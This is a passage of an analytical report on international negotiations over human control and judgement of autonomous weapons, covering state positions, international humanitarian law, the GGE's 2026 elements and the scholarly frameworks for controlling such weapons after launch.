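Ireland made a counter-proposal under which people would have to keep the judgement needed to determine that a weapon's effects will comply with IHL, and the capacity to give effect to that judgement throughout the system's operation. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the afternoon meeting, Singapore responded with the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when nobody has time to intervene usefully. Finland observed that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. Germany liked most of Ireland's wording but suggested dropping the reference to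 the whole operation, because it might still imply constant oversight.

Ireland specified in its text that constant direct control was not required. Norway said that if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply that judgement to the system at that moment. The ICRC said that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of the particular attack.

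Before a raid, an officer might judge that anything approaching a Patriot battery from a certain direction at the speed of a ballistic missile is a ballistic missile, and set the battery to fire automatically only at such targets. The ICRC's condition can still hold without anyone approving each shot. If friendly aircraft start using the same airspace half an hour later, the officer's judgement is out of date, and on Norway's reading the crew must be able to change the limits or put the launchers on standby. Singapore's example shows only that people cannot step in during the last seconds of an engagement, not that they cannot do so between engagements.

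The worry about constant supervision had some basis, because some participants did want something close to it. Sri Lanka opposed any reference to "indirect" control, which it regarded as a loophole for machines to attack without active, real-time supervision. In its statement to the May 2025 consultation, Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that "human control should be exercised at the time of attack, not long before", because proportionality depends on the expected civilian harm and the military advantage, and both can change quickly. Limits set in advance can meet this concern only if the situation stays roughly as the commander expected.

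### Does control have to be human?

The chair said he had changed the wording because several delegations found it unclear and ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". The United States, Israel, the UK, South Korea, Japan, India and Australia supported the change or said they were comfortable with it. Portugal, Egypt, South Africa, Pakistan, Norway and Sri Lanka were among those who preferred "human judgement and control". Several of the states that disliked the new wording would still accept it if the rest of the package was strong enough.

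Part of this dispute was about whether "judgement" or "control" should come first. Egypt argued that judgement is the basis of the idea, because a person first judges what the law requires and then uses control to carry that out. It was concerned that if control came first, a system might pass as compliant because of its technical mechanisms alone. Austria made a similar point. China considered judgement part of control, but was willing to return to the wording that put judgement first. Japan agreed with the African group that judgement comes first, but supported the chair's wording.

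The important difference in 2026 was that "human" no longer came before "control". In its written statement to the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to make sure that "human" was "linked to both 'judgment' and 'control'". The word order cannot have been the main problem, because Digital Watch summarises the rolling text of November 2024 as treating "human control and judgement" as essential, which also puts control first.

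The British delegation gave the fullest case for leaving out the term "human control". It argued that armed forces control what they do in many ways, and that human mechanisms are only one part of this. It preferred the term "measures of control", which may apply to people, to the weapon, or to the way and place in which people use it. In its view, what matters is that these measures carry out a human judgement about what the law requires. The next day, the UK said that because measures of control can operate at different points in the chain of command, training and instructions should cover the whole chain as well as the operator (United Nations, 2026). The United States added that weapons have contained automated controls for decades.

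Pakistan replied that only people take such measures. They draw the boundaries of the area, limit the duration, choose the target profile and keep the means of switching the weapon off. If the text says "human judgement" but leaves "human" out before "control", readers may conclude that a machine can control itself. Norway added that technology lets people hand more and more tasks to machines, so the text should make clear that people still have to interpret the law, apply it to the facts and impose the result on the system.

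To some extent, the UK and Pakistan were using "control" for different things. The word can refer to a geographical limit in a weapon's software or to the act of setting that limit. The UK is right that the limit works without a person, and Pakistan is right that somebody has to set it. The two views would lead to the same result as long as people set every limit, but to different results if the weapon can change its own limits.

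Delegates argued about that case. The chair's draft would have barred a system from substantially modifying its target or mission parameters unless a human carried out or authorised the change. Israel wanted to forbid only modifications that would violate IHL, because software could make lawful changes within limits that people had set earlier. Türkiye was concerned about weapons that lose contact because of jamming or a cyber attack, and suggested that a person could instead authorise the later use of a modified system. Belgium wanted to tighten the draft. It said the wording would let a manufacturer's employee who had no part in the operation approve new parameters proposed by the weapon.

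### Care and capacity

When the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" in March 2026, its delegation argued that the phrase met IHL requirements and better reflected the flexible standard in Pentagon policy, according to Mako and Al-Thani. The GGE had already used "good faith" in its 2019 report, which says that people make certain judgements in good faith using the information available to them at the time, as India and the United States both recalled in September. Many delegations nevertheless rejected the proposal as too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law, Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

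Pakistan made the clearest objection to relying on care. In September it said that care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. If diligence alone is enough for people to give effect to their judgement, a diligent commander has met the requirement regardless of what the weapon could do.

Suppose a commander wants to send a loitering munition to search a valley for armoured vehicles for two hours. She studies the test results, the map and the latest reports, finds no civilians in the valley and launches. The weapon has no radio link. After forty minutes, families fleeing another battle drive into the valley. The commander took care and judged in good faith, but she cannot stop the weapon now that she knows the families are there.

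The American position has some merit. The law judges commanders by what they could expect, and Singapore rightly reminded the session that the law does not require perfect prediction. Armies also lawfully use weapons that nobody can call back once fired, such as artillery shells. But the person who fires a shell chooses where to aim it, and it lands soon afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon can select its target long after the last human decision. Ireland was concerned about this interval, because a determination made once before activation means less the longer the weapon operates.

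By September the American position had moved closer to Pakistan's. The US delegation said that people need to give effect to their judgements through control, directly or indirectly, including through measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this and thought the remaining differences might be smaller than delegations believed. In reply to Ireland, the United States also suggested measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, but only "to the extent feasible". The commander in the example has no radio link, so such measures would not be feasible for her. Ireland's text would have required her to keep the capacity to act, so she would probably have needed a radio link or a much shorter search.

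States objected to the second sentence of the chair's package for opposite reasons. New Zealand, Norway and Pakistan feared that its condition would make a determination before launch sufficient, so that a legal opinion could replace control. The United States and Israel thought it required too much, because existing law requires no specific determination of compliance. Israel proposed to require only that the use of the weapon "will comply" with IHL. But nobody can know in advance that an attack will comply, so someone has to predict it, and that prediction is not very different from the determination Israel wanted to remove.

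### Does the law already require human control?

If IHL already requires human control, governments that use autonomous weapons must ensure it now, even if they never sign a new treaty. Otherwise, only governments that agree to a new rule will have to follow it. This is one reason delegates spent so long debating whether a text describes existing law or adds to it.

No IHL treaty contains the phrase "human control", and few supporters of human control claim otherwise. In May 2025 the UK conceded that the law does not require human control in its own right, but said it was essential for complying with the existing requirements of IHL. Denmark and Australia took much the same position in September. Supporters therefore have to base their argument on other rules, above all Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

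Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets, refrain from disproportionate attacks, and choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The commander with the loitering munition cannot check each vehicle, because she does not know which ones the weapon will find. She can still check that only military vehicles in that valley match the target profile, and estimate how many civilians might be nearby. To do this, she must be able to predict, at least roughly, what the weapon will do. If she cannot, she must shorten the search, reduce the area, narrow the profile or use something else.

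The ICRC argues that the law already requires human control over a weapon's effects, because existing rules require users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. This argument is persuasive for the decision to launch, because a commander has no basis for her judgement if nobody can anticipate what the weapon will do.

The article also supports the argument that the law addresses persons. People plan and decide, and an army cannot discharge a commander's duty by giving it to a machine. Czechia, which opposed any new legal standard, insisted that technical systems may recognise or classify objects but that the legal assessment must remain with human beings. The United States agreed that people have to exercise judgement to determine what the law requires. There was thus little disagreement that the judgement must be human. The argument gives less support to a requirement of human control,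 because a person can make a legal judgement and leave a machine to carry it out.

The period after launch is more difficult. Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. Norway argued that this duty requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change, and that a determination made before activation will therefore not always be enough. A later paragraph requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Austria had cited that paragraph in 2025 as evidence that human control is not far from existing law.

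Unlike Article 57's duties on planning, its duty to cancel an attack does not specify who must act. Finland noted that an autonomous weapon's own software may be able to abort an attack at a stage when no human could. If the weapon recognises a red cross on a vehicle and turns away, the army has arguably complied. Proportionality is harder to automate, because someone has to decide how much the military advantage is worth and whether it has changed since the launch. Article 57 therefore gives good support to human judgement and to control over effects, but weaker support to a general duty to ensure that a human can intervene with every weapon until it strikes.

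Türkiye, like the United States and Israel, has not joined Additional Protocol I. Such states are bound only by rules that have become customary law, which requires consistent practice by states and a belief that the law demands it. Türkiye argued that practice on autonomous weapons is still forming, so no customary rule of human control exists, although it fully agreed with human control as a matter of policy. This is a strong argument against a separate rule, but a weaker one against the ICRC, whose case rests on the older rules about attacks. The United States accepts that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to any use of an autonomous weapon. Any government that accepts this still has to explain how people can apply those rules to a weapon whose effects they cannot limit.

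Positions on the law did not always match positions on the wording, as the September debate shows.

| Participant | Does IHL require human control? | Position on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes, in the form of control over a weapon's effects | Wanted all the listed measures to be mandatory |
| United States | No. Control and judgement help to implement the law but are not legal standards | Welcomed "control and human judgement" |
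| Israel | No. Existing law is sufficient and contains no separate rule of this kind | Welcomed the new wording and wanted to delete the required determination |
| Türkiye | No customary rule exists, though control is good policy | Wanted an explicit statement that constant direct control is not implied |
| Russia | People must exercise control, but each state decides how | Wanted to delete the condition about anticipated effects |
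| China | Accepted that compliance needs human judgement and control | Wanted human control at the core, but found limits on duration and area too restrictive |
| India | Accepted that compliance needs control and human judgement, but did not see the listed measures as necessary in themselves | Comfortable with the new wording |

Russia took the least expected position. In May 2025 it said that the "context-appropriate" formula had no general relation to international law, yet in September it objected that the chair's second sentence might exclude human control from judgments about compliance with IHL. It also asked who would decide whether a commander had forecast the effects correctly. A state can firmly endorse human control if no one else may examine how it exercises that control. China also supported the principle firmly but was cautious about the limits.

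Delegates also disagreed about which body of law the text should mention. The chair had proposed a reference to "international law, in particular IHL". Portugal and Chile wanted this broader phrase partly because human rights law also applies in armed conflict. The United States suspected it was an attempt to give control and judgement a legal status they did not have under the rules on attacks. It proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", which resembles the CCW's preamble. Norway thought the two versions meant much the same thing.

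Some states considered it irrelevant whether a rule already existed. Pakistan argued in March 2026 that the GGE should ask whether its safeguards could meet present challenges, and should not reject words because they were missing from older law. Austria had said in 2025 that states are free to develop the law when technology creates new problems, as they did in the treaty on cluster munitions. This seems right about what a treaty body can do, but in a body that decides by consensus, states that see no existing duty can also block a new one.

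On 4 September, before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to the United Nations transcript. Three days later, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the same report as affirming that compliance with the law requires "human control and judgment", putting "human" back in front of "control".

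## What have states agreed about the human role since 2018?

Türkiye and Human Rights Watch could each find support in the September 2026 report because its language came from eight years of compromise. The GGE listed possible principles in 2018, lengthened the list in 2019, added practical measures in its 2023 report and adopted a set of elements in 2026. All these texts needed consensus, and none is binding.

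### The guiding principles of 2018 and 2019

In August 2018 the GGE agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". Its 2017 report had left responsibility for deploying new weapons with states. The 2018 principles added that human "responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States must also ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Under another principle, policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were a person.

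Under these principles, a government cannot excuse an unlawful strike by saying that the weapon made the decision. But the principles do not settle which decisions people have to make. An officer who switches a Patriot battery to automatic mode has made a decision about its use and can be responsible for it, even though the software then picks the targets. The phrase "chain of human command and control" does little to settle this either, because it describes an army's hierarchy, and an army with a good hierarchy can still own weapons that nobody in it can influence.

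In 2019 the group added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction, and the states parties endorsed the whole list that November. Under this principle, interaction "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages of the life cycle", and it should ensure that the use of the weapon complies with international law. The amount and quality of interaction needed depend on the operational context and what the system can do.

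The principle gave the human role an agreed purpose but set no minimum level of human involvement. On a generous reading, engineers could satisfy it by testing target-recognition software for two years, and nobody would need to do anything during the attack. Interaction only "should" ensure compliance, whereas states "must" retain responsibility and ensure accountability. The GGE's report that year went slightly further and called human judgement essential for complying with the law. The United States could easily accept this because "judgement" was the term it already used.

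### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

The principles did not specify which weapons governments had to give up. In May 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons against people. It recommended that states regulate all other autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them, and by requiring human supervision that allows people to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

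Diplomats call this structure the two-tier approach. Switzerland described it to the GGE in September 2026 as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. The approach is attractive to governments that already rely on ship-defence guns and air-defence batteries, because they can support a prohibition without giving those up. It also lets states avoid deciding whether autonomous weapons as such are acceptable. They still disagree about which weapons to prohibit, and in particular about whether a lack of human control is enough reason to prohibit one.

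The ICRC's recommendations did not persuade Russia, the United States, India or Israel. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), these four states were chiefly responsible for preventing negotiations on new law, which 40 countries had called for by the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Few states supported an American proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct. The conference gave the GGE ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures", a mandate Human Rights Watch called vague.

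The GGE's report of May 2023 nevertheless outlines the two tiers. States must not use weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. For other weapons, states must ensure compliance with international law throughout the weapon's life cycle (summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, 2023). When necessary, they should limit an operation's types of target, duration, geographical scope and scale, and train and instruct the operators.

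An officer planning an attack could act on that list, unlike the guiding principles. But the report's prohibition added nothing to existing law, since using a weapon that cannot comply with IHL was already unlawful. And because the report calls for limits only "when necessary", a government that judged none necessary could set none and still be following it.

### The rolling text of December 2025

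The GGE's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to produce elements of an instrument, which delegations debated through the chair's rolling text. The 18 December 2025 version is provisional throughout, on the understanding that no part had consensus until the whole text did. It shows fairly well what the group, before its final year, thought it might accept.

The prohibitions in the GGE on LAWS' December text cover attacks on civilians and weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise comply with IHL. A further prohibition applies if users cannot anticipate and limit a weapon's effects as IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use". This prohibition is the most relevant to the human role because it depends on what the user can foresee at the time, so the same loitering munition might be lawful over open sea but unlawful over a town.

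The text places human control among its regulations, so it does not prohibit a weapon solely for lacking such control. It holds that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed for compliance with the law, and it lists five measures by which states should ensure it. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that when the chair discussed the text with observers in January 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow for meaningful human control. Others objected that the text treated legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations.

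Observers also disliked an exemption in the December text. States were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair said he had taken this exemption from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. One participant replied that the chair had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

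The December text is much more specific on accountability than the guiding principles. States must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. They should also give operators understandable interfaces, and instructions and training on what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. It is hard to hold operators responsible for the result if they have none of these.

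### The elements of September 2026

The chair circulated a draft report on 7 July 2026 and a revised one on 3 September, according to UNODA's list of documents. On the evening of 4 September, with the text still unfinished, he proposed that the group stop the clock and reconvene. The group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, although the official date is 4 September. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the text is non-binding.

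Paragraph numbers are unreliable for comparing the drafts because they changed between versions. The measures on control were in paragraph 36 of the July draft, paragraph 37 on 3 September, and paragraph 36 again a day later.

#### Capability, not purpose

Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system. On 4 September the chair recorded the group's understanding of it in a formal meeting, and the United Nations has published the transcript. The words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so whether a system fits it does not depend on the system's intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals that used those criteria and had not adopted them.

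Under the chair's reading, the description covers any system that has the relevant capability when somebody uses it, whatever its intended purpose. Patriot would therefore seem to qualify even while its crew runs it in semi-automatic mode. A test based on purpose would have been easy to avoid, because a government could have said that its air-defence battery was designed for a crew to operate, even though the battery can also fire by itself. States may not let such a broad reading stand, since the paragraph leaves room for future understandings. The December version mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

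The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, and it determines which objects in that category to engage, the weapon still fits the description.

If an officer sees six tanks on a road and fires a missile that chooses among them, the missile apparently falls outside the description, because she has determined the group. If she sends a munition to look for any tanks in the next valley, it falls within the description. This distinction is sensible because in the second case she does not know what is there. No delegation challenged the chair's account when he asked for comments, though an understanding read out by the chair carries less weight than words in the report.

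#### Control and human judgement, before and after

A week later, the chair described the adopted elements to the preparatory committee for the Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, they include a requirement for control and human judgement, a description of how people exercise them, and related measures. The table shows the main provisions on control and judgement alongside the December text.

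| Subject | December 2025 rolling text | Adopted elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the weapon's use requires | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Purpose of the requirement | Compliance with international law, in particular IHL | Compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict |
| Legal assessment | By a human, with due regard for ethical considerations | No reference to ethical considerations |
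| Changes the system makes to its own mission | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Covered by paragraph 36(d), which in Türkiye's view permits autonomous functions within parameters that a person authorised earlier |
| Permitted targets | "Military objects" only | The ICRC reported this restriction missing from the July draft and asked for its return; no account of the adopted text mentions it |

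Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgement" because the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control. Readers therefore need the whole paragraph to tell whose control the report means.

The July draft still limited scale, target type, time, space and the number of engagements, and required that people be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists both provisions among those to retain, and the organisation did not include either in the losses it reported after the session.

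#### What the final days removed

Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support.

Dropping the reference to design and development matters for control because engineers have to build in much of what an operator will later need. A commander cannot add a radio link to a munition during an attack. The December text required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in design and development as well as in use. Part of this requirement survives through legal reviews, in which a state checks a weapon before adopting it. The December text said states "should" conduct these reviews, but judging from Türkiye's statement on the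 near-final draft, the wording was "must" by 4 September. Türkiye added that such formulations only reflect obligations each state already has, so the stronger verb may change little in practice.

The four technical qualities were in this set of drafts for a shorter time. Predictability, reliability and traceability were missing from the December text, and observers complained in January that the chair had dropped language on them that states had agreed earlier. All four qualities were in the July draft, in a paragraph that the ICRC linked directly to the prohibition on weapons with uncontrollable effects. A commander cannot anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed terms of IHL, so on 3 September the chair tried to keep the paragraph by defining them more closely. The group adopted the report without them. In the chair's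 summary, the remaining requirement is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapon in different circumstances. This serves some of the purpose of the four terms but gives engineers less to test.

On 3 September the chair also deleted the paragraph against manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil, New Zealand, the Philippines and Chile regretted the deletion. His reasoning about the wording was sound, but the result is odd because the elements prohibit using certain weapons and no longer rule out making them.

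It is less certain how far the text narrowed its legal basis. Human Rights Watch reports that the basis went from all of international law to IHL alone. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is on its face wider than IHL, and supporters of human rights law can argue that it covers their rules too. The earlier wording allowed for those rules without such an argument.

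The prohibitions also remain close to existing law. The ICRC had asked the group to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, so that the text would do more than restate IHL. The group in Geneva kept the ICRC's preferred structure of prohibitions and regulations, but its July draft did not include the ban on targeting people, one of the two prohibitions the ICRC had proposed in 2021. Human Rights Watch called for the same ban during the September session but was willing to leave it to later negotiations.

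Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours. The chair called the outcome monumental. They were judging it by different standards, as the elements are weaker than the July draft but stronger than the 2023 report, which had no agreed characterisation of the weapon and no comparable account of how people exercise control. Austria, which had hoped for much more, called the common understanding "no minor feat".

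### The votes in New York

The General Assembly does not need consensus, so its votes show how states divide when no single state can block a text. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The 2024 resolution passed by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and the 2025 resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The totals changed little between 2024 and 2025, but the United States switched from voting in favour to voting against.

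The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that the UN Charter, IHL and international human rights law all apply to these weapons. A large majority of states in New York accepted a reference to human rights law that the GGE in Geneva could not keep. In October 2026, 163 states voted in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution that the ICRC described as a call to negotiate an instrument. The full Assembly votes later, usually in December.

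These resolutions are not binding, and a vote for one does not commit a government to a particular treaty. Support for negotiating within the CCW was much smaller. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the end of the September session, the number had risen to 70 of the 128 parties, but a majority is not enough in the CCW.

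### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE had recommended to the Review Conference that the parties consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group would continue. At the preparatory committee in September, Austria argued that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve none of the outstanding problems. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

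Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference launch negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story. The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November without accepting their proposal. Instead, it gave the GGE two years, until 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal nature. Anews reports that the GGE may recommend a binding protocol.

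The choice of verb was deliberate, because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president told reporters. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports the replacement as "develop", probably a translation of the same word. RTS named the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement, while advocacy groups blamed most of that week's obstruction on Russia. Those groups have a side in the debate, but their account fits what Russia had said publicly in September.

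Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and said that one was still possible. The conference president was also pleased. He expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate, so the two-tier approach is still under consideration.

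The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Brazil's ambassador, whose country had sponsored the failed proposal, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

Tegmark's complaint is a little unfair. The 2021 mandate also used the word "elaborate", but it covered only "possible measures" and gave the group ten days. The new mandate is for an instrument, sets a date, and follows a text that every party has accepted. That is closer to negotiation than the states that refused the word may acknowledge. But the group still works by consensus, so in 2028 either Russia or the United States alone can prevent it from recommending a binding protocol.

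## What must people be able to do to control an autonomous weapon?

The elements that states adopted in September 2026 call for control and human judgement and list measures to secure them. An officer about to launch a weapon needs to know more concretely what she must find out and set before the launch, and what she must still be able to do after it. Three papers written between 2015 and 2020 break this task down, each from a different starting point.

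Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began with weapons that armies already use without controversy. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range knows about the target only through sensors and computers, but still controls the shot. Someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on may also be firing a weapon, but has no meaningful control over it. The two people differ in what they know and whether they use it to decide, so Horowitz and Scharre put informed decisions at the centre of their definition.

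In its background paper to Richard Moyes's talk at the April 2016 meeting, Article 36 (2016) started from IHL, which requires people to make certain judgements about each "attack". One attack may include several strikes on several vehicles, and the law does not say how large an attack can be. The organisation feared that autonomous weapons would broaden the meaning of "attack" until a single judgement covered a whole operation, including strikes that would have been unlawful if anyone had considered them separately. It therefore asked for meaningful control over *individual* attacks.

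In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) start from the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. They treat control as whatever reduces or compensates for the user's uncertainty about a weapon's effects. At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, experts tested different control measures on fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. No single combination of measures suited every scenario.

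| | Horowitz and Scharre | Article 36 | Boulanin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | Design, testing and training that allow effective control | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Limits on targets, area, time and effects, with fail-safes |
| The user's knowledge | Enough to ensure that the action is lawful | Accurate information on the outcome sought, the technology and the context | Enough for reasonable certainty about the effects |
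| The surroundings | Something to know about | Something to know about | Something to control as well, for example with exclusion zones |
| Intervention after launch | No general requirement | May be necessary if the weapon operates for longer | Necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings |
| Accountability | Follows from informed decisions | A separate element of control | A reason for control, not a separate measure |

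All three accounts require a person to understand the weapon and the place where it will be used well enough to foresee roughly what will happen, but none requires a person to approve every shot. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, comes close to this position. It proposes to test for meaningful human control by looking at time, geography and "discernment".

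The main disagreement is over whether people must be able to call off an attack. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting any attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. This is a good argument against a duty covering every weapon, but a weaker one against Article 36, which had in mind weapons that operate long enough for the commander's information to go out of date. Boulanin and colleagues demand the most, but they allow an exception for some weapons aimed only at objects, if limits on the weapon and its surroundings already keep civilians safe.

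They are also the only ones to treat the surroundings as something to be controlled separately. Armies have long done this with landmines, which nobody can supervise, by fencing off minefields and putting up warning signs. Those measures did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. Fences and signs can support other forms of control, but they are a poor substitute for them.

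The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) has since set out a stricter standard than "sufficient" information. It requires users to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. Nobody could do that for a weapon that can move freely around a province for a week. The assessment becomes manageable only if people first limit what could happen, which is the purpose of most of the measures below.

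### Limits that people set before launch

The type of target determines which mistakes are likely. Engineers build target profiles into the weapon, using features such as a vehicle's shape, heat, weight or radar signature. Planners then choose among the profiles or narrow them for the mission. Boulanin and colleagues accept that if a profile covers only warships or incoming missiles, a user may sometimes assume that everything matching it is a lawful target and will remain one until the weapon stops operating.

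That assumption fails for a house that is a lawful target only while enemy forces are using it. To a sensor, the house looks much the same after the soldiers have left, so the weapon may correctly match it to a target profile and still carry out an unlawful attack. A loose profile that fits an army lorry may also fit a civilian one. Planners can add a list of schools and hospitals that the weapon must not strike, but this does little to protect an ambulance on the road. People are the most difficult targets, since a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Boulanin and colleagues expect that any weapon aimed at people will need close human supervision, or even remote control, in which case it is no longer autonomous.

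Limits on area and duration keep the weapon within the situation the commander assessed. Designers have to make such limits possible, and planners set them for each mission. An operator can also impose them directly by fixing a gun in one place or switching it on for only ten minutes.

How well a commander understands an area depends on more than its size. Article 36 notes that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area on land. An area limit can also fail technically, for instance if jamming of satellite navigation causes the weapon to misjudge its position. A time limit can fail even when all the equipment works, if civilians arrive sooner than expected. The commander's aims may also change, so that she no longer wants an attack she ordered two hours earlier.

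### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a loitering munition searches farmland for armoured vehicles. A simple formula gives the number of wrongful attacks to expect:

expected wrongful attacks = *d* × *A* × *T* × *q*

Here *d* is the number of civilian objects resembling the target that appear per square kilometre per hour, *A* is the area in square kilometres, *T* is the time in hours, and *q* is the chance that the weapon mistakes one such object for a target. The values that follow are invented.

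If *d* is 0.2, a tractor or lorry of roughly the right size appears in each square kilometre every five hours. Over 50 square kilometres and six hours, the munition comes across 60 of them. If *q* is 0.02, it wrongly attacks 1.2 of them on average. If the commander restricts the search to 10 square kilometres and one hour, it comes across only two and wrongly attacks 0.04 on average.

A limit on the number of engagements works differently because it does not prevent the first mistake. Planners set the limit before launch, unless the munition has a single warhead and so can attack only once. If false matches are independent, the chance of at least one in the larger search is 1 − e^−1.2, or about 0.70. A munition limited to one attack will therefore carry out at most 0.70 wrongful attacks on average instead of 1.2, and fewer if it finds a real tank first. With a limit of two, the maximum is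 about 1.04, only slightly below 1.2. The limit is also much less useful if an army launches ten munitions at once and applies it to each one separately.

The assumption that errors are independent is often wrong. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the software has a flaw that makes it attack every farm vehicle it encounters, and that without the flaw it makes no mistakes. The expected number of wrongful attacks is still 1.2, but there is now a 98 per cent chance of none and a 2 per cent chance of 60. In this case, a limit of one engagement reduces the expected number to 0.02. Such a limit is therefore most valuable against a danger that Horowitz and Scharre raised, a failure that leads a weapon to attack many wrong targets.

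The estimate of *q* may also be wrong. If the true value in the field is 0.1, the larger search leads to six wrongful attacks on average. Engineers estimate *q* in tests under conditions they choose, but an enemy will use decoys and camouflage. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE's March session, warned that realistic simulations can indicate the behaviour only of simpler, deterministic systems. This is probably too strong, since tests can reveal something about complex systems too, but an error rate measured on a test range may not hold in a very different valley. This problem helps explain why Human Rights Watch wanted the GGE to restore its wording on predictability and explainability. A commander who cannot learn why a weapon made a mistake has little basis for estimating how often it will make others.

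The value of *d* is not constant either. A road that is empty at noon may be full of refugees by three o'clock, so the sixth hour of a search can be far more dangerous than the first. The formula also leaves out civilians standing near a real tank and the house that soldiers have just left, so it covers only some of the harm that a commander has to consider under the rules on distinction and proportionality.

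The smaller search, however, covers much less ground and will find fewer tanks. If the commander wants to cover all 50 square kilometres for six hours, she can order 30 small searches, but the expected number of wrongful attacks then rises back to 1.2. Splitting up the search reduces this number only if somebody reassesses the situation between searches and cancels some of them.

### Decisions that people make after launch

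Reauthorisation means that a person has to decide again before the weapon moves on to another attack, so that an old decision does not cover new circumstances. Article 36 derives this requirement from the law, reasoning that if people must judge each attack, a machine may not go from one to the next without a new human judgement and some means of acting on it.

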